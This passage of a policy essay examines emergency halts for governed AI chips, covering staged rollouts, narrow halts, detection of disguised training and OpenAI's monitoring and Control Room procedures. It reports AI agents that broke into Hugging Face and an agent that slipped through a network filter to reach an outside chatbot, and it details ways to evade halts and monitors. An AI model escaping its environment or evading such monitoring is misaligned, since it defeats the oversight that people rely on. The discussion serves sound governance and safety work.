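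Strict values also have drawbacks. A limit of 10²⁵ entered instead of 10²⁶ would pass the check. If a dangerous model needed fewer than 10²⁵ FLOPs, the authority would have to stop all jobs on the affected chips or send a new ruleset by a slower route. The designers would therefore have to guess, years in advance, what an emergency might require.

### What a chip should do with a malformed order

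Cloudflare's servers now keep the last good configuration when a new one is unreadable. This is nearly always right for a website, but a chip's last good configuration usually allows it to run, so under the same rule an unreadable halt order would leave the chip running.

Chips should ignore any message without a valid signature. If they stopped whenever they received something unreadable, anyone who could send nonsense to a data centre could shut it down. Ignoring these messages gives a dishonest owner no new way to evade a halt order, because an owner who can garble an order on its way to the chip can also block it.

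An order with a valid signature and an impossible value is harder to handle. The authority evidently wanted to stop something, but it's unclear what. If the chips ignore the order, each hour until a corrected one arrives costs r, the hourly harm from delay. If they all stop, each hour costs the value of their lost work, which is $10 million for a million chips at $10 an hour. Stopping is cheaper only if r is above $10 million, about seven times the threshold for skipping the stages in the worked example. Many emergencies that justify an immediate order would therefore not justify stopping every chip when the order is mistyped.

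Ignoring the order is the better default if somebody finds out quickly. The guarantee processor should report the rejection immediately so the authority can correct the order within minutes, and expiring licences should stop any chip that never accepts it. As a compromise, the chip could switch to the baseline ruleset for ten minutes. That would pause a dangerous training run if the baseline forbade large jobs, but it would also interrupt every other large run in the world.

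The authority's staff should be able to catch most malformed orders before sending them by loading each one into a copy of the guarantee processor's actual firmware. A separate checking program is less reliable because it may share the author's mistakes, as CrowdStrike's validator did.

The response to a bad value also needs testing. In November 2025, Cloudflare's servers checked the list against the limit of 200, but the newer software crashed when the check failed. The older software kept running and gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked people. Similarly, a guarantee processor that replaced an unreadable FLOP limit with zero would stop every job.

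### Stages of a few minutes

Even with tested code and a strict form, the authority should probably keep some stages. Cloudflare's outages suggest how short they could be.

| Outage | What spread | First alarm | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2019 | A firewall rule, everywhere at once | After 3 minutes | After 27 minutes |
| 18 November 2025 | An oversized list, everywhere at once | After 3 minutes | After about 3 hours for most traffic |
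| 5 December 2025 | An off-switch, everywhere at once | After 3 minutes | After 25 minutes |
| 20 February 2026 | Deletions, one after another | After 17 minutes | After about 5 hours |

A five-minute first stage would probably have caught the three worldwide faults, as long as the alarm could detect trouble in a few canary servers as quickly as it detected a collapse of the whole network. But a stage that short would miss faults like the one in February, which affected a growing minority of customers and took 17 minutes to attract attention.

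Short stages make false alarms less likely, because few chips fail by coincidence in five minutes. If 1% of chips fail on an ordinary day, a canary group of 1,000 has about a 3% chance of losing any in that time, and would lose two or more only about once in 1,700 rollouts. An alarm that went off at the second failure would seldom be false. This assumes that chips fail independently, but a broken cooling system could stop a whole cluster, so the authority could require failures in two separate clusters before raising the alarm.

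Joyner and colleagues at Google give a reason to keep the rollout speed adjustable. They describe a security patch that starts at a normal pace because nobody outside the company knows of the flaw. If attackers begin to exploit it halfway through, the company may want to speed up the remaining stages. An authority could likewise speed up a halt if, for example, it learned that a training run would finish a day earlier than expected.

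### Automatic reversal

In the three worldwide outages, recovery took 24 minutes, three hours, and 22 minutes from the first alarm. Much of that time went to finding the cause and getting access to the right tools. Software that reverses a change when an alarm goes off can act before anyone has found the cause.

*Scaling with safety*, by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues, describes Cloudflare's system for doing this, which works much like Amazon's. Each team sets a limit for its service, such as errors on fewer than 0.1% of requests over ten minutes. The engineers also replay records of past incidents to measure how quickly the system would have reacted. A halt system would have no past incidents to replay, so its operators would have to introduce faults deliberately.

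Reversing a halt is riskier than reversing a website update because it may restart the training run that the authority wanted to stop, so the halted company would have a reason to fake a failure. The alarm should count only jobs that the guarantee processor reports having blocked, not jobs that the owner says have stopped. But it must also count unresponsive processors as failures, and an owner can make processors unresponsive by unplugging chips. Requiring failures under several owners would make this fraud harder.

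The simplest way to reverse an order automatically is to let it expire. Orders in the early stages could last 15 minutes, after which the chips would resume running unless the authority had sent a longer order. A faulty halt would then end without a second message, unless the fault had also broken the timer. But an owner could escape a correct halt by blocking the longer order, and could then keep the chips running until their licences expired.

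After the February outage, Tuber and Trumic proposed a circuit breaker to stop changes that happen too fast or too broadly. A halt may have to be both fast and broad, so its circuit breaker needs a different test. The authority could estimate beforehand how many chips the order should stop, then pause the rollout if it was stopping many more. This would catch a FLOP limit set too low. It would also pause a correct order if the violation was larger than expected, so somebody would have to decide quickly whether the limit was wrong or the violation was larger.

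### One order from start to finish

Suppose the authority governs a million chips and installed the halting code last year. Licences last 30 minutes. At noon on Monday, the authority receives a warning that somebody is training a prohibited model, but it doesn't know which chips are being used. The proposed order would stop every job above 10²⁶ FLOPs.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Investigators begin to check the evidence. |
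| 12:05 | Staff fill in the form and load it into copies of the firmware. |
| 12:10 | The people who must sign approve a trial on 1,000 canary chips, which run permitted work and two test jobs. |
| 12:20 | The test job above the limit has stopped, and everything else is still running. |
| 12:30 | Investigators confirm the evidence, and the full order goes to 10,000 chips. |
| 12:35 | No alarm has gone off, and the order goes to 100,000 chips. |
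| 12:40 | No alarm has gone off, and the order goes to all the rest. |
| 12:41 | Every chip with a cooperative owner has the order, and new licences now require it. |
| 13:11 | The last licences issued without this requirement expire. |

The trial tests only the order's code, so it can run during the investigation. If the permitted jobs stopped too, staff would let the trial order expire at 12:25, correct the form and try again.

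After the decision at 12:30, the stages add only ten minutes. If each hour of delay does $2 million of harm, the ten minutes do about $330,000 of harm, far less than the tens of millions that short stages saved in the earlier example.

The trial also gives the company about half an hour's warning before the last stage if the owner of a canary chip tips it off at 12:10. That is just enough time to copy a large model's weights over a fast connection. When the authority fears theft or escape, it may have to skip the trial and accept the higher risk of a fault.

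The 13:11 finish also depends on the 30-minute licences. With three-day licences, an uncooperative owner could keep working until Thursday.

### When routine changes take the fast path

The main objection to a fast path is that people will use it for convenience, since anyone with a deadline has a reason to call a change urgent. Gergely points out that staged configuration slows down every release, while its benefits are hard to see because the outages it prevents never happen.

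Cloudflare's history supports the objection. In 2019 the company sent every firewall rule by the fast route, and in December 2025 its engineers used a fast route to turn off a test tool. Even the 2026 releases don't always follow the published cycle. According to the company's list, releases on 29 July, 30 September and 12 October included new rules that began blocking immediately, without the usual week of recording. Cloudflare didn't label any of these releases as emergencies, though it may have had good reasons for each.

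A regulator would face similar temptations. It might use an emergency halt against a company that was late with its paperwork, or to enforce a new limit a few days before the normal rollout could finish.

One option is to limit the fast path to halts. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different types of update could need different approvals and depend on other conditions. A guarantee processor could therefore accept a halt immediately but not activate any other ruleset until three days after it was signed. That would leave time for a staged rollout, and staff in a hurry could not waive the delay. The restriction matters most for updates that change how the chip accepts later updates, which Petrie and Aarne also allow, because a mistake in one of those could lock the authority out.

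This restriction limits what the message does, but not why somebody sends it, so a halt order against a company for late paperwork would still be allowed. A message that only switches something off can also cause harm, as Cloudflare found in December.

A rate limit, such as two emergency halts per chip in any 30-day period, would curb misuse for any purpose. But real emergencies can come close together. Cloudflare's emergency release of 1 October 2026, against a flaw that let attackers run commands on Citrix network equipment, was its third in three weeks, so the same limit would have blocked it. A hostile state could also provoke two minor halts and then begin a serious violation while the limit blocked a third. The limit therefore needs an override, perhaps one that requires more signatures, and orders that correct or cancel a halt should not count towards the limit.

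Logging is less burdensome and carries no such risk. Each guarantee processor could keep a signed record of the emergency orders it received, and the authority could publish its reasons soon afterwards. Cloudflare's public list of releases lets people count its emergencies and notice the exceptions. A log can't prevent misuse, though, and discourages it only if somebody reads the log and can object.

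These limits all make the fast path rarer, so operators get less practice with it. Graham-Cumming's colleagues lost five minutes in 2019 partly because they seldom used their emergency route. Joyner and colleagues recommend making the emergency system the regular one "turned up to maximum", so that operators exercise it with every ordinary release. For governed chips, ordinary updates and halts could use the same servers, message format and checks, with only the waiting times shortened for a halt. Drills would still have to test the shorter waits and the halting code, because ordinary updates would use neither.

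## Limiting a halt to particular chips, workloads or functions

If a halt order goes to 10,000 chips in a fleet of one million, a mistake in the order cannot stop the rest. A narrow halt can therefore take effect quickly without putting the whole fleet at risk, just as a stock exchange can suspend trading in one company's shares and leave the market open.

Narrow halts already exist in software. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator stop a single request, session or AI agent, or a whole company account, by blocking the credentials the agent needs. A similarly narrow halt on chips takes more information, and each way of limiting it can be evaded differently.

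| Limit the halt by | What the authority needs | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | An identity in each chip, and a registry | Moving the job to other chips |
| Owner or customer | Records of who is using each chip | Renting through another company |
| Site or country | A check on each chip's location | Moving the job elsewhere |
| Cluster size | Control over which chips may connect | Splitting the job among small clusters |
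| Workload | A way to tell training from other work | Disguising the training |
| Function | A limit on data sent between chips | Training methods that send less data |

### Devices, owners and places

The narrowest halt order applies to individual chips. Each guarantee processor's private key can identify it, and a registry would link that identity to an owner and site. Petrie and colleagues expect everyone to have the same ruleset, but an authority could grant or refuse licences for each device separately. Ansari considers a chip registry a near-term option, and notes that fewer than two dozen plants could make the most advanced chips in 2023.

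A narrow order should be sent only to the chips it covers. If the authority sent it to every chip and relied on each guarantee processor to check whether the order applied, a bug in reading the order could still crash the whole fleet.

A halt order often shouldn't target the chips' registered owner, because cloud providers own many of the chips and rent them out by the hour. An order against a customer has little effect until the provider identifies which chips that customer is using, which its billing records should show quickly. But if one provider cuts the customer off, the customer can split the job among several others, so the authority would need the same information from all of them.

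The authority can limit a halt by place only if it can verify where the chips are. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, can time a chip's replies, as the verifier does in the 5G design. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

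An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. A rule that stopped every chip in country A would therefore fail, because owners there would slow their replies. The rule has to let a chip run only if it can prove it is near a landmark in some other country. That works, but it also stops chips in other countries whenever their location checks fail. Whoever runs the landmarks could also stop a particular chip by ignoring its requests. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the requests anonymous and having chips trust landmarks run by several states.

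Stopping a whole site is simpler, provided nothing else important runs there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from other computing and from sensitive military installations. The recommendation is meant to protect the privacy of whatever else is in the building, but the separation would also keep a site-wide halt from cutting off unrelated services, such as a hospital's records system.

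### Cluster size and bandwidth

Frontier training needs thousands of chips working together, but most other work does not. An authority could therefore let every chip keep running and block only their use in large groups.

Petrie and Aarne describe a way for governed chips to form clusters that would allow a limited halt. The operator first declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority for permission to send data to the chips on its list, and receives an approval and those chips' public keys. It then creates a session key to encrypt its data and sends the approved chips an encrypted copy of that key. Other chips can't read the data. In an emergency, the authority could refuse new clusters of more than 1,000 chips and keep approving smaller ones. Clusters that already had their keys would keep running unless their approvals had a time limit, which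 the design permits. Short time limits would make clusters depend on the issuer's servers, as short licences do.

A cruder method is to cap the bandwidth between chips. Ansari discusses a proposal to limit traffic to under 1 gigabyte a second outside an approved "pod" of chips. No published analysis shows what cap would stop frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing. A rough calculation shows how much the details matter.

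Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, and each pod of 64 chips trains its own copy. After every step, the pods combine their gradients, the corrections each copy has computed. At two bytes per parameter, each copy's gradients take up 2 terabytes, and the usual method has each pod send about twice that. If the cap of 1 gigabyte a second applies to each chip, the pod can send 64 gigabytes a second, and the exchange takes about a minute. If steps normally take 20 seconds, the run slows to between a third and a quarter of its usual speed, so a run with two days left would need six to eight. If the cap applies to the whole pod, each exchange takes more than an hour, which effectively stops the run.

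Developers can get around a bandwidth cap by exchanging data less often. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, and a company in the middle of a training run would struggle to switch methods quickly. A cap therefore probably works better when imposed without warning than as a standing rule, since a company that expects one can prepare for it.

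Ansari also describes a scheme in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal speed. That would be too slow for a chatbot with many users, though a small job could still run.

### Work that no halt can stop

Designers can also limit every future halt by fixing in advance what no halt may affect. The baseline ruleset does this by guaranteeing chip owners some computing whatever the authority does, which is why Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights.

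They suggest two kinds of work that chips would always be allowed to do. The first is anything run on a cluster that is too small to be dangerous and has too little outside bandwidth to secretly be part of a larger one. The second is any workload that authorities have signed as safe, such as a particular model with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. If the authorities signed most popular models, most of the chips that serve users might never need an operating licence. Neither a faulty halt nor a breakdown of the computers that issue licences would then stop those chips.

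The weakness of the guarantee is that nobody can revoke it. Petrie and colleagues admit that an authority could not reliably fix a bug or loophole in the baseline, because it could not make owners install the correction. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside. They also see no easy way to decide how much the baseline should allow. A generous baseline leaves the authority little to govern with, while a very strict one is barely different from having no baseline at all.

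Irrevocable approval of a model is riskier still, because people may discover what a model can do long after they sign it as safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on finished models. If those models had been on an irrevocable list, no halt order could have stopped them on chips that applied the list.

A long approval that eventually expires would keep most of the benefit. If each signed workload stayed valid for a year and owners renewed it monthly, the licence issuer could be down for eleven months before a hospital's chips stopped running it. An authority trying to abuse its power would have to give the hospital nearly a year's warning. A dangerous loophole would also last for up to a year, which is still better than leaving it open permanently. Even a year may be too long for AI models, as opposed to weather simulations.

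### Telling training from inference

Most people who favor a narrow halt want to stop training but allow inference, the running of finished models. This requires telling the two apart. In April 2026, Ansari found that tests on disguised work were missing, but four papers have since reported such tests.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine readings NVIDIA's chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Judging 30 seconds of readings at a time, the classifier caught 98.9% of training and mistook 3.06% of other work for training. Over five rounds, they then invented disguises and retrained the classifier on them. When the evader knew how an earlier version worked and used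 a trick the new version had not seen, detection fell to between 43% and 87%.

An owner who controls the software can also forge those readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200. From 930 five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. Training is recognizable mainly by a brief dip in power when the software updates the model's weights, which happens because memory speed limits that step. The disguise that was hardest to detect involved training only a small set of added weights and placing each update within a long stretch of inference. The classifier detected it 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time with an extra rule for detecting the dip.

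The opposite approach is to record the permitted work and flag anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026) tried this on an H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

An inspector may be able to measure only a building's total power draw. During a large training run, that draw rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between computing and communicating. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tracked this rhythm in simulated data, even as it drifted, but other loads with a similar rhythm also set off their detector.

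| Study | Measured | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 98.9% of training caught, 3.06% of other work flagged | 43–87% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip, compared with permitted work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of samples caught |
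| Kimpson and colleagues | A building's power, simulated | At least 96% caught, 1% false alarms | At least 87% caught over a day |

The studies tested different disguises, so readers can't use the last column to rank the methods. In Kimpson's single-chip test, for example, the evader never adapted to the detector.

Disguising a training run also slows it, which matters if a halt is meant to gain time. Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. With a 69% cut, a run with two days left would take about six and a half days. The method that worked best against the building's meter kept the chips busy but made training less efficient, so small test models needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same quality.

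### What the errors mean for a halt

Suppose 600,000 of a million governed chips are running inference when the authority orders all training to stop. If each chip decides once, from one 30-second sample, whether to stop, a 3.06% error rate would wrongly stop about 18,000 of the inference chips. That is a serious outage, but a halt on all workloads would have stopped all 600,000.

The result is much worse if chips keep checking. An hour has 120 such samples, and if the errors were independent, about 98% of inference chips would be flagged at least once in that hour. The true figure would probably be lower, because the errors probably cluster in certain kinds of job. Kimpson's monitor is far less prone to false alarms because it needs several suspicious samples close together to raise one. But even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would come to 68,000 an hour across 600,000 chips.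 That rate is estimated from a single alarm, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

Missed training matters less, at least when nobody is hiding it. A run missed in one sample will probably be caught in the next, and the authority doesn't have to flag every chip, because a large run can't easily do without half of its chips. The authority can therefore use a strict test, and might stop a cluster only if most of its chips looked like they were training over a period of several minutes. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so a regulator can move the threshold without retraining the classifier. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a sensitive setting. That makes sense for choosing which sites to inspect, but an automatic halt should use a less sensitive one.

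A strict test gives no protection against errors that affect many chips at once. When Kimpson left prompt-reading, an ordinary part of inference, out of the recordings of permitted work, the monitor flagged every sample of it. An honest company that launched a new kind of service could lose the use of all its chips for the same reason. Corrupting the recordings could also let a dishonest company hide a run. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of concealed run, with no false alarms to reveal the problem.

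A guarantee processor could do better than a power probe because it has access to the data and instructions. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers declare each operation and that the processor recompute a sample to check the declarations. The authority would then be checking a declaration instead of inferring the operation from indirect signs, but the method still needs substantial research.

Even with a perfect classifier, a halt that exempted inference would not stop a rogue AI agent that is breaking into other companies' computers, because the agent is doing inference. Some training also looks a lot like inference, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time generating answers for grading. Stopping training suits a treaty breach or a race to build a more dangerous model. If a rogue model is already running, the authority would do better to block that model wherever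 it runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises this possibility for a world in which most AI chips are governed, but doubts that it could offer strong guarantees, since some chips would probably be left out.

### What a false halt costs

Hardware faults often interrupt large training runs. *FailBench* (2026), which compares ways of handling these faults, calls failure at this scale "routine rather than exceptional". *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, with about 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes and restarting the whole run takes up to 10 minutes. A conventional run of that size would therefore spend only 44% of its time training.

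Developers limit the work lost in a halt by saving checkpoints, which are complete copies of the run's state. Meta saves one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives 30 minutes as typical. A sudden halt therefore loses about 17 minutes of work on average, and restarting takes additional time. In total, an hour-long halt delays the run by about an hour and a half, which is 0.05% of the 116-day run in the earlier example.

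Inference has no checkpoint to resume from, so a request that arrives during the outage fails, and the person who sent it notices at once. Good figures for that loss are hard to find. Suppose an hour of a training chip's time is worth $10, as before, and an hour of an inference chip's time is worth $50 to its users, which is a guess. With 400,000 chips on training and 600,000 on inference, falsely halting all of them for an hour costs about $36 million. Halting only training costs about $6 million, or $7 million if the classifier also stops 18,000 inference chips, so a halt that spares inference would be worth having even with a mediocre classifier.

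Meta's new method for coping with constant GPU failures makes it harder to halt a training run by blocking particular chips. The method divides the run into 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, and when a GPU fails, the other 11 replicas resume training after about three minutes. This raises the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%, but it also means an authority can no longer stop the run by blocking one chip. Training software may also treat a blocked chip as a broken one and replace it with a spare. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the company's monitoring detects a lost GPU in 10 seconds, compared with a default wait of about 10 minutes. An order to halt a run should therefore cover the whole cluster, including its spares.

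### Stopping gradually

A few minutes' notice would let honest owners save a checkpoint and spare them most of the 17 minutes. It would help a violator very little, because they already have a checkpoint at most about half an hour old. The exception is an emergency in which the next few minutes matter, such as a theft in progress. Inference services could use the same notice to finish current requests and send new ones to chips the order doesn't cover.

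A second reason to avoid an abrupt stop is its effect on the electricity grid. Generators have to match demand from moment to moment, so when a large load vanishes, they briefly produce too much power, and frequency and voltage rise. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 10 megawatts. A site with 300,000 would draw about 300 megawatts, and a fleet of ten million about 10,000. Blocked chips still use some power, so a halt would reduce demand by less than these amounts.

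Data centres have already dropped off the grid in bulk by accident. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid, recorded its first major case in July 2024, when a fault on a transmission line led data centres to disconnect about 1,500 megawatts (Lauby, 2026, *NERC Large Load Actions*). The data centres' own protection systems disconnected them, not the utility's equipment, and voltage rose to 7% above normal, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*. The operators had to step in, but EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* describes the event as manageable.

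Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that on 22 July 2026, after a similar fault, data centres in Northern Virginia shed roughly 3,000 megawatts and frequency spiked. NERC (2026) says its planning studies had not predicted losses like these. In May, after finding that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads, it issued a Level 3 alert, which tells them to take specific steps. A reliability standard was due for adoption in December.

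These events were accidents, but a halt order could cause the same drop on purpose. The drop might be larger, since the order could reach every data centre in a region within a minute. Licences that all expire at once would have the same effect.

Spreading the halt over several minutes would make the drop in power demand more gradual. If a region's chips draw 1,000 megawatts, stopping them over ten minutes removes 100 megawatts a minute. The authority should stagger the order by cluster, because stopping chips at random would stall whole training runs at once, as random canaries would. It cannot stagger the chips within one giant run, but the operator can soften the drop. Salpekar and colleagues describe a "power smoother" that prevents abrupt changes in consumption when a failure stalls all 98,000 GPUs. In their test it also delayed recovery by 45 seconds, which they say they can now avoid.

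Restarting chips needs the same care as halting them. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that large computing loads can cause similar trouble when they come back. If a halt expires everywhere at three o'clock, every chip will be due to resume at once. A random delay of up to 20 minutes for each cluster would avoid that with little disruption.

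### Displaced work, missing chips and selective orders

The main objection to a narrow halt is that a company can move the work elsewhere. If the order covers only one of its sites, the company could copy its latest checkpoint to a second site in about half an hour and restart training 10 minutes later. A narrow order therefore needs to cover the training job wherever it runs, as well as the hardware.

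FlexHEG designs offer a way to halt a particular training run. Petrie and colleagues propose that guarantee processors attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording the computation that produced it. An order could then bar governed chips from resuming any checkpoint that carries the banned run's receipts. A further rule could keep the model encrypted so that only governed chips could read it. Without that rule, the company could continue the run on ungoverned chips, which would not check the receipts.

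The authority also can't name chips it has lost track of. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that a site with 10,000 H100-class chips can't be identified from outside by its power use, because plenty of other buildings also draw 10 megawatts and the owner could generate the power off the grid. The simulated meter might recognise the power pattern of training, but somebody would first have to suspect the building and install one. Missing governed chips would still stop when their licences expired, but nothing similar would stop ungoverned chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects that small numbers of ungoverned chips would remain available to malicious actors.

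The political objection that narrow halts are easier to misuse may be harder to meet. An authority that halts every chip in the world also halts its own country's companies, so it has a strong reason to be sure that the halt is needed. An order against one foreign company does that authority's country almost no harm. A state that expected to be a target might refuse to buy governed chips at all. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that if one bloc built the guarantee processors for another, deliberate flaws in the licence mechanism might let it restrict the other's chips. Petrie and colleagues would like authorities to be able to prove how they have used their licensing powers. An authority can easily prove that it issued a licence by producing it, but proving that it did not issue one is much harder.

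An order could prohibit a type of conduct instead of naming a target, for example by stopping every unlicensed run above 10²⁶ FLOPs. Such a rule would also apply to the authority's friends, while still stopping only the chips doing the prohibited work. It requires reliable on-chip metering, which does not exist yet. A determined authority could also still choose a limit that affected only its rival.

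## Emergency rules agreed and tested in advance

Under a precommitted emergency rule, the parties agree on the trigger, scope and duration of a halt, then install and test it, all before any emergency. The slow work is therefore finished when an emergency starts. The rule is also harder to aim at one rival than a limit chosen during a crisis, because when states agree on the limit years earlier, nobody knows which company will cross it first.

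Little of this work has begun. Gruetzemacher finds extensive research on preventing a loss of control over AI, but very little on what to do after one. MIRI wants countries to build the technical and legal means for a joint halt before they need it. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, describes the switch in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* as mostly "a set of safety procedures and protocols" for companies and governments. It also sketches an international rule. A leader with evidence that a system trained with a certain amount of computing is catastrophically dangerous would tell other leaders, and all of them would shut down systems trained with a similar amount. The rule has a trigger and a scope, but states would have to settle several other things before anyone could build it into a chip.

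### The parts of a rule

The example below is a rule against one kind of treaty breach.

| Part | What the parties settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which evidence justifies a halt | Chip records and an inspector's power readings both point to an unlicensed run above 10²⁶ FLOPs |
| Scope | Which chips the order covers | The cluster doing the run, its spares, and any chip that loads its checkpoints |
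| Action | What those chips stop doing | All training |
| Duration | When the halt ends by itself | After 24 hours |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides in time | The halt starts 30 minutes after the alert |
| Test schedule | Who rehearses the halt, and how often | A live drill on 1% of chips every week |

The easiest part to overlook is the default, which applies when the 30 minutes are over and the responders still can't tell whether the alarm is real. Let q be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm a halt would prevent if it is, and F the harm a needless halt would cause. Halting is better when qH > (1 − q)F, or equivalently when q > F/(F + H).

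Stopping one training cluster of 10,000 chips for an hour costs about $150,000 at the earlier figure of $10 per chip-hour, including the time lost to restarting. If H is $10 million, the halt is worth ordering when there is at least a 1.5% chance that the alarm is real. Stopping the whole fleet of a million chips for an hour costs about $36 million, so the chance would have to be above 78%. "Halt unless somebody clears the alarm" is therefore a sensible default for one cluster but reckless for the fleet, unless the danger is far greater. If H is $1 billion, the required chance for the fleet falls to 3.5%.

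### What can be done in calm times

With a precommitted rule, the authority writes and stages the halting code long before the alarm. Lawyers can review the rule without time pressure, and states can debate what counts as a violation while none of them is accused of one.

Even if the parties agree in advance that an unlicensed training run above 10²⁶ FLOPs justifies a halt, somebody still has to judge at the time whether the trigger has been met. That means deciding, for example, whether jobs at two sites belong to the same run, or whether the power readings come from a climate model.

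This limits what precommitment can achieve. In the earlier example, sending a rushed order to the whole fleet carried an expected cost of $100 million from faulty code and $400 million from a mistaken decision. If years of testing cut the chance of a fault from 5% to 1%, the expected cost of faulty code falls to $20 million, but the expected cost of a mistaken decision stays the same, so the total falls by only 16%.

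The larger gain comes from using some of the saved time to check the evidence. One hour of checking was worth $200 million in that example because it halved the chance of a mistake. An authority that no longer has to spend three hours writing code, as in the noon example, could spend one of those hours checking and still act two hours sooner.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's emergency procedure has most of these parts, although it covers the company's own models, not governed chips. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published five weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, explains how the procedure works.

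The trigger is an alert from an automated monitor. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any reasoning they can read. If a critical security boundary has probably been breached, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

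The scope of the monitoring depends on how dangerous the model is. For models at least as capable as one called Sol, it covers all reinforcement learning, as well as evaluations that involve tools. After OpenAI decided on 7 August that a newer model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the monitoring to everything Astra did with tools.

The 30 minutes come on top of the time it takes to send the alert, which OpenAI aims to do within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting the activity. An hour could therefore pass with both targets met. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers. At that rate, monitoring 600,000 chips would take the computing power of another 120,000.

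The published procedure sets no maximum length for a pause and no schedule for testing one. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a failed stop on 20 September 2026. An agent in a supposedly isolated training environment found a gap in the network filter and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

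If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the pause came two hours late. The monitoring had worked and someone had answered the page, but the stop itself, the easiest part to rehearse, failed. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, a much wider halt than the original alarm required.

By November, OpenAI had a dedicated system for stopping work. OpenAI's *Control Room* says it tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the monitor sends the job's identity number to Control Room, and the next time the job requests output from a model, the software checks its permission and refuses. Halting can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions, a delay OpenAI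 is trying to eliminate.

In effect, each job has an operating licence that lasts at most 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. A very short chip licence involves the same tradeoff, which is easier to accept here because the lost work is OpenAI's own research.

The monitors can already pause some jobs without waiting for a person, and Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". September's failure suggests that those procedures need frequent testing. Two days before the failure, California's governor signed an order telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

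### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have had pre-agreed trading halts since 1988, the year after a crash in which US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. The current US rule is based on the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, every US exchange stops trading shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings a second 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The two smaller thresholds stop applying at 3:25 pm, shortly before the market closes, and each can halt trading only once a day.

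Until 2020, a market-wide halt had happened only once, in 1997, under an older version of the rule. As the pandemic spread, 7% falls in the index triggered halts four times in eight trading days, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. Trading stopped and resumed each time as the rule required. It is harder to know whether the halts calmed investors, and on 16 March the index still closed 12% down.

Nobody had to decide in March 2020 whether the trigger for a trading halt had been met, because it was a 7% fall in an index. A rule for AI chips would rarely have such a clear trigger. The exchanges also hold industry-wide tests of the halt, and their rules require the most important trading firms to take part in at least one a year. These tests are a useful model for chip owners, whose equipment also has to stop and restart.

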